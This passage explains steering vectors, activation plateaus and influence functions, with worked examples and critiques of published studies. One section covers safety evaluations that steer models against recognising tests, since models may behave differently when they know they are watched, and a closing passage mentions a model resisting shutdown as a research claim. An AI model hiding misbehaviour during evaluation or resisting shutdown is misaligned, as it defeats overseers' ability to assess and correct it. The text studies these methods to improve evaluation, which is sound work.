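In the three-token example, the slope at zero greatly overstates the effect of a large push. In a deep network, the slope can also understate that effect, because later layers may cancel out almost all of a small push. Researchers call the range where this happens an activation plateau.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, pushed GPT-2 Small's residual stream at an early layer in 100 steps of 0.5 and measured how far the activations moved after the last layer. The stream typically has a length of about 56. The distance grew slowly at first and then sharply. For pushes towards the activation of another real text, it rose fastest at step 41 on average, a push of length about 21. For pushes towards random points with the same mean and covariance as real activations, it rose fastest at step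 52.

The effect also depends on the activation a push starts from and the one it moves towards. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually moved one prompt's activation after the first layer towards another's. When the prompts were similar, such as two sentences identical except for the last word, "mist" or "dust", the output of Qwen2-0.5B changed almost linearly. When the prompts called for different continuations, the output stayed nearly constant at first, changed sharply about halfway along, then levelled off. The logit difference between the two prompts' top predictions also jumped, so the nonlinearity doesn't come only from the final softmax.

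Janiak and colleagues describe the flat areas as stable regions with sharp boundaries. They tested models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that the boundaries became sharper with model size and with training. Models with random parameters responded almost linearly. Gemma was an exception among the model families they looked at. In Qwen2-1.5B, the curves were smoother when the researchers intervened after layer 7 instead of layer 1, but still had a clear jump.

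A gradient taken on a plateau doesn't show where the plateau ends, so, as with the saturated attention head, it can greatly underestimate the effect of a large push. Measuring the effect directly at low strength has the same problem. If α = 2 is still on the plateau and has an effect of 0.01, scaling linearly predicts 0.04 at α = 8, even if the effect jumps at α = 5. Doubling a measurement taken just past the jump will probably overstate the effect at twice that strength. In safety tests, a vector with no visible effect at low strength may therefore still have a large effect at higher strength.

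### Pushing in two directions at once

Plateaus may help a model suppress interference between its features. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions can't make all their directions perpendicular, so each active feature slightly disturbs the others. In theory, computing with such features requires the network to suppress these disturbances while staying sensitive to the features. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) looked for signs of this by pushing activations along pairs of directions.

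They rotated an activation a towards a direction d by an angle θ without changing its length:

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · d⊥

Here d⊥ is the part of d perpendicular to a, scaled to length 1. For each pair, they set a threshold for how far the activations near the end of the model had to move, and recorded the smallest angle that reached it. They did this for each direction separately and then for mixtures of the two. Let x and y be the amounts of push along the two directions, each as a fraction of the amount that reaches the threshold alone. (The amounts are proportional to the sine of the angle.) The mixtures that just reach the threshold then fit the curve

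xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

With p = 2, only the combined length of the push matters, after each direction is scaled by its threshold. With a larger p, mixtures are less effective than pure directions. If p were infinite, each direction's threshold would apply independently.

The median exponent was 2.30 for pairs of concept directions in Gemma-2-9B, such as wealth and gender. It was 2.02 both for pairs of random directions and for differences of means between randomly paired texts. The result for concept directions held in five other models, with medians between 2.11 and 2.50 across all the variations tested, including other layers and adding the vector instead of rotating.

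Mixtures are only slightly less effective with an exponent of 2.3 than with an exponent of 2. In an even mixture, each direction needs 74% of its own threshold instead of 71%. The plateau matters more than this difference when steering vectors are added. If two vectors each go 80% of the way to their thresholds, neither reaches its threshold alone, so someone who added their separately measured effects might predict a small change. But 0.8²·³ + 0.8²·³ is 1.20, which exceeds 1, so together they cross the threshold. The same would happen with an exponent of 2, because the exponent describes how directions combine and a value of 2 doesn't imply that the response is proportional to the strength.

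Steering along two directions at once can still produce text that combines their themes. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim steered Gemma-2-9B along its poverty and female directions together, it completed "The other day I met someone who" by describing a homeless woman. But they measured the exponent p using distances between activations, which don't show how strongly each theme would appear in the text. The plateaus may also have another cause, such as a general robustness that the network acquires in training. In preliminary experiments, directions chosen for a high exponent didn't otherwise behave like features, so a high exponent isn't enough to identify a feature.

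### Where a straight line works

The best evidence for linear estimates comes from weak steering with effects measured in log-odds. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared 14 directions for each concept, ranging from one that classifies texts well to the difference of means, Δμ. They steered truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They set each direction's strength so that all 14 had the same small side effect, measured as the average KL divergence between steered and unsteered predictions on neutral text.

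Their first-order formula assumes that only the part of a push along Δμ changes the behavior, in proportion to its length. For a direction w, it predicts

S(w)/S(Δμ) ≈ (a_w/a_Δμ)·cos(w, Δμ)

where S is the steering effect, a_w and a_Δμ are the strengths that produce the allowed side effect, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the directions. In all six combinations of model and concept, the predicted effects correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 to 1.00. For truthfulness in Qwen, the formula gave 0.33, 0.79 and 1.11 for three of the directions, and the measured ratios were 0.25, 0.80 and 1.12.

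The formula's predictions correlate with the measured ratios, but some are far too low. For truthfulness in Gemma, the correlation was 0.91, yet the formula predicted 0.53 and 0.58 where the measured ratios were 1.07 and 1.03. It also predicted too small an effect for sentiment in Llama and Qwen, where the part of the push perpendicular to Δμ evidently contributed. The formula is more useful for finding good directions than for predicting how well they will work.

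All these comparisons use one small side-effect level, so they don't test whether an effect scales with strength. Sadeghi and Becker reread their saved curves at a quarter to four times the allowed side effect. Since the side effect grows with roughly the square of the strength, this covers about half to twice the original strength. Across this range, the best steering direction stayed well away from the best classifier, and for truthfulness in Llama and Qwen, a direction near the best classifier had 13% to 27% of Δμ's effect. Comparisons between directions therefore seem to hold under moderate changes in strength.

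Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, varied the strength itself. They steered seven models from short time horizons, such as "this afternoon", towards long ones, such as "in fifty years". As they raised the steering coefficient c from 0 to 1, they fitted the probability of "long" with a logistic curve:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−k(c − c₀)))

The median R² over 468 fits was 0.99999. Rearranging the formula gives log(P/(1 − P)) = k(c − c₀), so a logistic curve is a straight line in log-odds, though it is far from straight in probability. For prompts that named a time explicitly, the median k was 13.4 and the median c₀ was 0.33. With these values, P rises from 0.012 at c = 0 to 0.9999 at c = 1. Extrapolating linearly from the slope at c = 0 predicts only 0.17 at c = 1.

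These fits are weaker evidence than they appear to be. P seems to be the output of a linear classifier that reads the final layer, so no one checked whether the generated text changed in the same way. Errors in log-odds near the ends of the curve barely change an R² computed on probabilities. For example, if the log-odds reached 7 instead of 9, P would still be 0.999. The steepness k was also about three times higher for interventions in the last quarter of the layers than in the first quarter, so a line fitted at one layer can't be used to predict the effect at another.

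### From log-odds to behavior

Near-linear curves don't rule out plateaus, partly because the curves can be averages. Sadeghi and Becker averaged their effects over many questions or reviews. If every prompt responded with a sudden jump, and the jumps were spread evenly between α = 0 and α = 10, the average would rise in a straight line over that range. The line would predict each prompt's response badly even though it fit the average well. The depth of the intervention may also matter. The plateau experiments mostly intervened in the first few layers, while Sadeghi and Becker steered at about 44% of the model's depth.

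Even if a prompt's log-odds respond linearly to steering, the model's answer may not. A model that always gives its most likely answer switches only when another answer overtakes it. Suppose a wrong answer leads the right one by 0.5 in log-probability, and two steering vectors each reduce the lead by 0.3. Neither vector changes the answer alone, but both together do. If the lead were 5, even both together would not change the answer.

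Sadeghi and Becker observed a similar difference when they steered models towards "unknown" to make them abstain instead of giving wrong answers. Steering raised abstentions by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma on questions where the model had rarely repeated its wrong answer in further samples, but by only 5, 4 and 2 points where it had nearly always repeated it. A random direction with the same side effect did much less, but at higher strength it also affected uncertain answers far more than confident ones.

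## Whether a steering vector works across inputs and settings

Using one steering vector on many inputs assumes that it changes the model's behavior in much the same way on all of them. This assumption is separate from linearity in the steering strength α, because a vector could have a linear effect on every prompt and still make the model more honest on one and less honest on another.

Let g be the gradient of the metric M with respect to the activation on a given prompt. To first order, adding αv to the activation changes M by α(g·v). The steering vector v is the same for every prompt, but g varies. For example, let v be (1, 0) and let three prompts have gradients of (2, 1), (1, −2) and (−1, 2). At α = 1, the first-order changes in M are 2, 1 and −1. The average change is positive, but M falls on the third prompt, and raising α to 2 doubles that fall. To first order, v raises M on every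 prompt only if the angle between v and every gradient is less than 90°. A difference-of-means vector doesn't guarantee this, because it comes from activations and contains no information about gradients.

### Examples pushed the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect of steering on each example separately, whereas earlier work had mostly reported averages. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most written by a language model to test for a particular trait. For example, a question about short-sightedness offers a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. The metric M is the logit of the answer that matches the trait minus the logit of the other answer.

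They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to M. They call an example anti-steerable if the slope is negative, which means that steering towards the trait makes the matching answer less likely relative to the other one. In several datasets, almost half of the examples were anti-steerable, though the model's answer doesn't necessarily change in these cases.

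Some of the variation came from the answer labels. Tan and colleagues had randomized whether the matching answer was A or B, so that the vector wouldn't just point from one letter to the other. Steering still worked better for one of the letters, and which one depended on the dataset. Suppose steering raises M by 1 through the trait and also shifts the logits by 2 in favor of B. M then rises by 3 when B is the matching answer and falls by 1 when A is, so half the examples are anti-steerable and the effects form two clusters. Tan and colleagues saw two clusters in some of the least steerable datasets, including the one about immediate rewards. The labels explained much of the variance in some datasets but little in others.

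They also built vectors from plain prompts and applied them to prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Datasets that were easy to steer in the original setting usually remained so (rank correlation 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen), but the average effect was weaker. Vectors also tended to transfer less well when the unsteered model behaved differently in the two settings, although this correlation was weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). This is inconvenient for safety work, which often aims to produce behavior that a model wouldn't normally show.

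The same datasets tended to be steerable in both models (rank correlation of 0.769), so Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Two models are a small sample for that conclusion. Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, in *Steering off Course*, tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models and found that the methods' effectiveness varied widely.

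### What predicts reliability

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) looked for an explanation for this unreliability in the activations used to build the vectors. The study tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets from the same collection, with 250 training pairs for each vector and 500 test examples. At α = 1, about a third of all test examples moved the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

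One predictor was how well the training examples agreed. Each training pair gives a difference between two activations, and v is the average of these differences. Braun measured agreement as the average cosine similarity between each difference and v. Across the 36 datasets, agreement had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the average steering effect and −0.78 with the share of wrong-way examples.

The other predictor was how well v separates the two groups of activations, measured by the discriminability index

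d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of each group's positions along v. If both groups have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, the best cutoff puts 16% of activations in the wrong group at d′ = 2 and about 2% at d′ = 4. Datasets with a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer wrong-way examples. The two predictors overlap, with a rank correlation of 0.71 between them.

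The correlation between agreement and effect size is partly a result of how v is computed. If all the differences have the same length r, their average cosine with v equals ‖v‖/r. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel, which makes v shorter. Braun found that a typical difference was about twice as long as v in the most steerable datasets, which corresponds to an average cosine of 0.5, and more than four times as long in the least steerable, which corresponds to one below 0.25. Every vector was added at α = 1, so less agreement also meant a smaller change to the activations. The length of v can't change the sign of g·v, so the correlation with wrong-way examples is better evidence that agreement predicts reliability.

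These measurements take little computation, so a researcher can make them before steering. Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Predictable Steering*, found that across five datasets with Gemma-2-9B-IT, d′ identified the best layer to steer. Where d′ was high, the position of a generated token's activation along v also predicted whether steering would succeed on that example. This per-example prediction is less useful for the datasets where a warning matters most, because they tend to have a low d′.

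### Whether nonlinear representations are the cause

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable because models often represent behaviors nonlinearly, so no single direction approximates them well. Braun acknowledges that the evidence for this is correlational. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, mention poorly chosen training data as another possible cause. For behaviors that hardly respond to steering, Tan and colleagues suggest that the dataset may be too small or of poor quality, or that the model may represent what we call one behavior as several.

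Noise can lower the agreement among training differences without making the steering vector worse. Suppose half of the differences are (1, 5) and half are (1, −5). Their average is (1, 0), and each difference has a cosine of only 0.20 with that average. If the gradient is (2, 0) on every prompt, steering with the average still works equally well on all of them.

The answer labels probably add noise of this kind. Braun's standard method records activations at the answer letter, so every difference includes a change from A to B or from B to A. If the letters are balanced, these changes cancel in the average, but they still lower the cosine between each difference and the average. For example, if the letter change is perpendicular to the trait's component and three times as long, every cosine is 0.32, even if the trait's component is identical in every example.

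A dataset that mixes concepts can produce wrong-way examples even if every concept is linear. Suppose half of the questions test one trait, with training differences of (2, 0), and the other half test another, with differences of (0, 2). The steering vector is their average, (1, 1). On a question about the first trait with a gradient of (1, −2), adding (2, 0) would raise M by 2, but adding the steering vector would lower it by 1. Splitting the dataset by trait and computing a steering vector for each half would solve the problem without a nonlinear method.

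Braun's main argument against blaming the training data for poor steering is based on a comparison of seven types of training prompt, which combined instructions, solved examples and prefilled answers. For the same dataset, different prompt types could produce vectors that pointed in very different directions, with average cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Yet a dataset that was hard to steer with one prompt type was usually hard to steer with the others. Braun infers that the model's representation is the main cause. But all seven types used the same questions, so the result is evidence against prompt format as the cause and doesn't rule out mixed or ambiguous questions.

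The experiment also casts doubt on scattered differences as a cause. When prompts gave instructions and left out the answer letter, a vector built from only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector for most datasets. If the differences have equal lengths, this requires an average cosine with v of about 0.7, compared with 0.5 for the best datasets under the standard method. But the average share of wrong-way examples fell only from 33% to between 26% and 28%. If scatter were the main cause of unreliability, reducing it this much should have lowered that share further. The higher agreement may come partly from the instructions themselves, which were the same for every pair in a dataset.

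Braun also trained linear classifiers on the activations. In a dataset that was hard to steer, the two groups overlapped along v, but a classifier found another direction that separated them completely. This separation is little evidence that the model represents the behavior linearly, because the classifiers were fitted to 1,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates each, and a linear classifier can separate almost any labeling of so few points in so many dimensions. Separation on held-out examples would have been informative.

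Computing g·v on each test prompt would be a more direct test. If its sign depended mainly on the answer label or the type of question, mixed data would be the more likely explanation. If the sign changed with the activation's position even among similar questions, a nonlinear representation would be more plausible.

### Curveball steering

If a representation is curved, the right steering direction depends on the starting activation. Suppose a model stores a quantity as an angle on a circle. At 0°, the direction that increases the angle is (0, 1). At 180°, it is (0, −1), so adding (0, 1) decreases the angle. A linear approximation is accurate near each point, but no single vector increases the angle at both.

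Tan and colleagues distinguish local from global linearity. They say every continuous function is locally linear, though strictly the function must be differentiable. Successful steering on prompts similar to the training examples may therefore show only that the prompts are close together. A global direction should also work on prompts very different from those examples.

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, vary the direction with the activation. Their method uses kernel principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation after a nonlinear transformation, in this case a polynomial of degree 2 or 3. It works in four steps:

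1. Convert the current activation a into a small set of coordinates φ(a).
2. Move these coordinates by α along the line between the averages of the two training groups.
3. Convert the result back into an activation, using an approximate inverse of φ.
4. Add back the part of a that the coordinates didn't capture.

The path is straight in the new coordinates but curved in activation space. For small α, the push is α times the slope of the inverse at that point, so its direction varies with the input. At α = 0, the fourth step returns the original activation exactly.

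Raval and colleagues report that Curveball steering consistently beat straight vectors on behavioral traits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. It also substantially improved many emotional traits in open-ended text. In tests on artificial data from spheres of different sizes, it strayed about a third as far from the data as straight steering did when the spheres were most sharply curved.

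The artificial test favors curved steering because the radius of the spheres shrank by a factor of 200 as the curvature increased, while the range of steering strengths stayed the same. The same step was therefore up to 200 times longer relative to the sphere, and a long straight step leaves a small sphere. A curved path corrects this finite-step error, but a lower steering strength would also reduce it.

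Their evidence that real activations are curved also has a weakness. They trained neural networks to compress activations into a few coordinates and reconstruct them, then measured the shortest path between two points through the reconstructed space. They divided the path's length by the straight-line distance between the compressed coordinates and took ratios far from 1 as a sign of curvature. But if the reconstruction multiplied every coordinate by 5, the ratio would be 5 even in a flat space. The improvements on real models are better evidence for the method, but they don't show that curvature explains the wrong-way examples. A method with input-dependent directions could also do better on a mixed dataset whose concepts are all linear.

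### From chat to agents

Researchers usually choose a steering strength using single questions in a chat, but the model may later run as an agent that uses tools over many steps. They commonly measure how well steering transfers by dividing its effect in the agent setting by its effect in chat at the same strength. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, argues that this ratio mixes up a change in how much strength the vector needs with a change in how large its effect can become.

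Suppose the effect in chat at steering strength α is α²/(α² + 25), which reaches half of its maximum at α = 5. One agent has the same maximum effect but needs twice the strength to reach any given level. In another agent, the effect is 40% of the effect in chat at every strength.

| α | Effect in chat | Agent that needs twice the strength | Ratio | Agent with 40% of the effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
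| 5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 60 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

At α = 5, both agents have a ratio of 0.40. Increasing the steering strength would solve the problem for the first agent but not for the second, and a test at one strength can't distinguish them.

Pinto measured full curves in both settings for eight combinations of model and steering task. For all five combinations in the main analysis, the ratio was below 1 at some strengths and above 1 at others. For one Qwen2.5-7B vector, it ranged from 10.05 to 0.84. Pinto had earlier classified models by whether they amplify or weaken steering in agents, but these results show that the classification depended on the strength tested.

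Pinto therefore compares the strengths at which the curves reach their midpoints. From chat to the agent setting, the midpoint rose about 21% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 4.84 to 5.85, and fell 37% for the Qwen vector, from 33.0 to 20.6. Yet at some strengths, the ratios for these two models were almost the same, 1.00 and 1.04. The increase for Llama is less certain, because its confidence interval included zero in a secondary analysis that left out the highest strengths.

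The curves' upper plateaus agreed to within 0.013 between chat and agent settings. Pinto doesn't conclude that the largest attainable effects were equal, because the curve for a vector that suppresses refusals reaches its plateau when no refusals remain, however many there were at the start. Pinto's attempt to predict the shift failed on new data, so a researcher has to measure the curve again in the setting where the model will be used.

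Even a full curve can be misleading if the output becomes incoherent. For one OLMo-2-7B vector, the effect in the agent setting was 0.995 at a strength of 30 but −0.005 at 43, after the output had become incoherent. The curve fit included this collapse as part of the steering effect, which put the midpoint 20.4 higher in the agent setting than in chat. But the measured effect first crossed 0.5 at a strength 3.6 lower in the agent setting than in chat. Pinto excluded this case from the conclusions.

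### Random vectors and tests that a model recognizes

A random-vector control adds a vector of the same length as the steering vector but in a random direction. Pinto used at least five random vectors for each combination, partly to find the strength above which the steering vector's results no longer differed clearly from theirs. This control matters when a safety evaluator steers a model to find out how it would behave if it didn't recognize it was being tested.

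Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of test scenarios, and in 12% after an evaluator subtracts a vector for "this is a test". If random vectors of the same length give 11%, the increase probably comes from disrupting the model. If they give 2% to 4%, the evaluator can conclude that this vector has an effect that most vectors of that length don't have. Five random vectors would still be weak evidence, because a steering vector no different from a random one would have the largest effect of the six one time in six. With 19 random vectors, the chance is one in 20.

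The random-vector control doesn't show that the model misbehaved because it no longer recognized the test. The texts used to build the steering vector may also differ in how formal or dangerous the situation seems, and subtracting the vector would then also change how the model represents those properties. A vector built from a different meaningful contrast, such as formal and informal requests, would be a better control than a random one. Vectors of equal length can also disrupt the model by different amounts, which is why Sadeghi and Becker matched their directions by side effect instead.

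If misbehavior stays at 2% under steering, then before concluding that the model is safe even when it doesn't recognize a test, the evaluator needs evidence that steering reduced recognition in the scenarios that matter. Recognition could fall on average but rise in some scenarios, just as a third of Braun's test examples moved the wrong way. The evaluator would therefore have to measure recognition in each scenario and check that the steered model could still do the task, since an incoherent model may be unable to misbehave. A steering strength chosen in chat could also be wrong for a scenario with tools. In Pinto's tests, it would have been too weak for Llama and stronger than necessary for Qwen.

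## What influence functions estimate

Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how a model's output would differ if one training example had been weighted differently. They concern changes to the training data, whereas attribution patching and steering change the activations of a finished model. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to deep learning in 2017.

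### Reweighting one example

Suppose a model's parameters θ* minimize J(θ), the average loss over N training examples. If one example, z, gets an extra weight ε, the objective becomes J(θ) + εL(z, θ), where L is the loss on a single example. Every example already has a weight of 1/N, so ε = −1/N removes z, and ε = 1/N adds a second copy. The response function θ(ε) gives the parameters that minimize this objective for each ε. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) derives the slope of θ(ε) at ε = 0 in a few steps.

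1. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0 for every small ε.
2. Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives H·dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, where H is the Hessian of J at θ*.
3. Solving for the slope gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*).
4. For an output of interest f, such as the log-probability of a certain answer, the chain rule gives df/dε = −∇f·H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*).

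Removing z therefore changes f by about ∇f·H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*)/N. Without H⁻¹, this would only measure how similar the two gradients are. The inverse Hessian divides by the curvature in each direction, so an example has the most influence in directions where the rest of the data hardly constrain the parameters. Computing H⁻¹∇f is the hard part, but a researcher only has to do it once and can then take the dot product of the result with each example's gradient.

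### The mean of five numbers

Take a model with one parameter θ whose loss on an example x is ½(θ − x)². If the training data are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, the best θ is their mean, 2. The gradient of the loss on the 10 is 2 − 10 = −8, and the second derivative of the average loss is 1, so the influence estimate of the change in θ from removing the 10 is −8/5 = −1.6. The true change is −2, because the mean of the other four numbers is 0.

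The slope is correct here, the problem is convex, and the loss is exactly quadratic. The error comes from the response function, which is

θ(ε) = (2 + 10ε)/(1 + ε)

The denominator is the curvature of the reweighted objective. Removing the 10 reduces this curvature from 1 to 0.8, so θ changes by −1.6/0.8 = −2. The influence function uses the original curvature of 1, so it estimates a change of −1.6. This finite-step error shrinks with the size of the step. For example, halving the weight of the 10 changes θ by −0.89, and the estimate is −0.80.

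In a linear regression, dividing the estimated change in the parameters by 1 − h gives the exact change, where h is the example's leverage. Leverage is the share of the curvature in an example's own direction that comes from that example. In this case h is 1/5, and with a thousand numbers it would be 1/1,000. But the leverages in a regression normally add up to the number of parameters. With 500 parameters and 1,000 examples they average a half, so a typical estimate is about half the true change. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) derives the corresponding formulas for the loss on the removed example itself. For the 10, they predict that the squared error will rise by 25.6, but it actually rises by 36, from 64 to 100.

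Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, applied this kind of correction to logistic regression on image, text and audio data. Plain influence functions typically underestimated the effect of removing examples, while the rescaled estimates were close to the results of refitting. The two methods agreed when examples greatly outnumbered parameters or when regularization was strong. In one test, they added a mislabeled image to the training data, and the plain method understated how much removing it would change the model's prediction for that image. Someone using plain influence functions to screen a dataset for poisoned examples could therefore underrate the most influential ones.

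The change in curvature affects the size of these estimates more than their sign. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) compared the influence estimate with a Newton step, which uses the curvature that remains after the removal. When the removed examples are copies of a single example, the model is convex and regularized, and the output is linear in the parameters, the Newton estimate has the same sign as the influence estimate and is at least as large.

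### Assumptions that neural networks break

The derivation assumes that the loss has a unique minimum, that training has reached it, and that the Hessian is positive definite, meaning the loss curves upward in every direction. Large networks usually have many sets of parameters that fit the data equally well, and developers often stop training early to save computation or avoid overfitting. The Hessian can then have directions of zero curvature, in which case H⁻¹ doesn't exist, or of negative curvature, in which case the parameters aren't at a minimum.

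Even if H is invertible, the estimate can miss what an example contributed. A model that predicts ax₁ + bx₂ might be trained on two examples with a target of 2, one with inputs (1, 1) and one with inputs (1, 0). The only perfect fit is a = 2 and b = 0. Both losses are zero there, so their gradients are zero, and so is the estimated effect of removing either example. If the second example is removed and training continues from these parameters, nothing changes, because they still fit the first example perfectly. But if training starts again from a = b = 0 without the second example, gradient descent ends at a = b = 1, and the prediction for (1, 0) falls from 2 to 1.

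### The 2020 results and the dispute over them

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with the results of retraining in networks of increasing size. The estimates were fairly accurate in small networks and often poor in deep ones. For the test image with the highest loss in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the estimates and retraining was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 in the much deeper ResNet-50. The correlation also varied a lot between test images.

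One experiment used small networks trained on the Iris dataset, which has 150 flowers, so that the exact Hessian could be computed. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units still lowered the rank correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, so approximating the inverse Hessian can't have been the whole problem. One network had a correlation of 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it.

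On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images, but the retraining results were noisy. Two more passes over the full training set, with nothing removed, changed the loss on one test image by 0.679. A change of that size could easily hide the effect of a single training image.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth. They blamed the earlier result on a lack of statistical testing. They also objected to two parts of the method:

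- A rank correlation can hide large errors. They show two sets of estimates that both scored about 0.85, although one matched the true changes apart from their scale and the other deviated a lot.
- Basu and colleagues had retrained from the trained parameters rather than from scratch. When Epifano and colleagues did the same on MNIST, the test loss jumped around during retraining, which suggests that the model had left its original minimum.

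Their replication differs, though, in that it computed influence for the last layer only and, on Iris, also retrained only that layer. Fitting a last layer to fixed features is close to a convex problem however deep the network is, so the test was unlikely to detect any loss of accuracy caused by depth. They also found poor correlations in larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. The dispute is therefore mostly about why the estimates failed and whether retraining from the trained parameters was the right standard.

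### Five gaps between the estimate and retraining

Bae and colleagues split the disagreement between full retraining and the influence estimate into parts. They removed 20 random examples, one at a time, and for each ran a series of procedures from full retraining to the influence estimate, changing one thing at each step.

- The warm-start gap is the difference between training again from scratch and continuing from the trained parameters, as in the example with a and b.
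- The proximity gap comes from damping, a constant λ that researchers add to the curvature in every direction so that they can invert the matrix.
- The non-convergence gap arises because further training changes an unfinished model even if no one removes anything.
- The linearization error comes from replacing the response function with a straight line.
- The solver error comes from computing the inverse only approximately.

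They measured each gap as the average distance between the outputs of two successive models on the training data. The output scales differ, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, tumor data | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Small MLP, clothing images | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
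| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

In the neural networks, most of the disagreement came from the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps. Linearization error added little, although it was far from negligible in the transformer, the only language model tested. However, these distances are absolute, so even a bad linear estimate will have a small error if removing one example hardly moves the outputs. The correlation between the estimates and the results of the corresponding exact procedure is better evidence for the linearization.

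### The question that the estimate answers

That exact procedure is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If θₛ are the current parameters, finished or not, and y(θ, x) is the network's output on x, the PBRF is the θ that minimizes

(1/N) Σ D(y(θ, xᵢ), y(θₛ, xᵢ)) + εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

The first term replaces the training loss with a penalty for changing the model's current outputs. D, the Bregman divergence, is the gap at the new output between the loss and its tangent at the old output. For the loss ½(θ − x)², D is half the squared difference between the outputs, and for cross-entropy it is the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. D is zero when the outputs don't change, so the current parameters are optimal at ε = 0 even if training stopped early. The second term reweights z as before. The third penalizes changes to the parameters and corresponds to damping.

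Damping changes the estimate most where the curvature is low. In a direction with curvature s, it replaces the multiplier 1/s with 1/(s + λ). With λ = 0.001, the multiplier barely changes for a curvature of 1, falls from 1,000 to 500 for a curvature of 0.001, and becomes 1,000 instead of infinite for a flat direction. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) points out that as λ grows, the curvature matters less, until the score ranks examples by plain gradient similarity.

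In the five-number example, damping changes the quantity that the influence estimate approximates. With λ = 1, the estimate for removing the 10 is −1.6/(1 + 1) = −0.80, and the PBRF is −1.6/(0.8 + 1) = −0.89. The estimate is now within about 10% of the PBRF, but removing the 10 still changes the mean by −2.

Bae and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. For five architectures on MNIST, they correlated the estimated changes in test loss with the changes from each exact procedure. The correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 with retraining from scratch and from 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF. The ranking was less reliable for LeNet, where the rank correlation with the PBRF was only 0.52.

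### Whether the PBRF rescues influence functions

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity, the PBRF, and aren't inherently fragile. They propose the PBRF as an alternative standard for testing influence functions, and other researchers have adopted it. For example, *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to predict the effect of adding or deleting a connection in a graph.

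Their case is strongest for the non-convergence gap. Suppose training on the five numbers had stopped at θ = 1.5. Continuing without the 10 would lower θ by 1.5, but continuing with it would raise θ by 0.5, so removing it changes θ by −2, not −1.5. When Bae and colleagues subtracted the effect of longer training on the full data, using small MLPs on four datasets, the correlation between influence estimates and the results of continued training rose from 0.05–0.44 to 0.52–0.92. Much of the apparent failure therefore came from a flawed comparison.

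The other two gaps are harder to dismiss. The warm-start gap can include an example's whole contribution, as it did with a and b, because training that continues from the final parameters may not undo what the example did earlier. The proximity gap depends on λ, so researchers who choose different values of λ are estimating different quantities, and none of these quantities is how the model would have turned out if it had never seen the example.

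Some uses of influence functions don't require them to predict the effect of retraining. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of a set of MNIST images and ranked the images by each one's influence on its own loss. Checking the top 20% was enough to find over 80% of the wrong labels. Dixon and colleagues used influence scores to decide which examples should count most when building a steering intervention, and judged the scores by how well the steering worked. But a safety researcher who says that a model wouldn't resist shutdown without certain documents in its training data is making a claim about retraining. The PBRF measures something else, so a target mismatch remains however accurately the influence function approximates it. Methods that differentiate through the training run estimate the effect of retraining more directly.

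### Making the Hessian manageable

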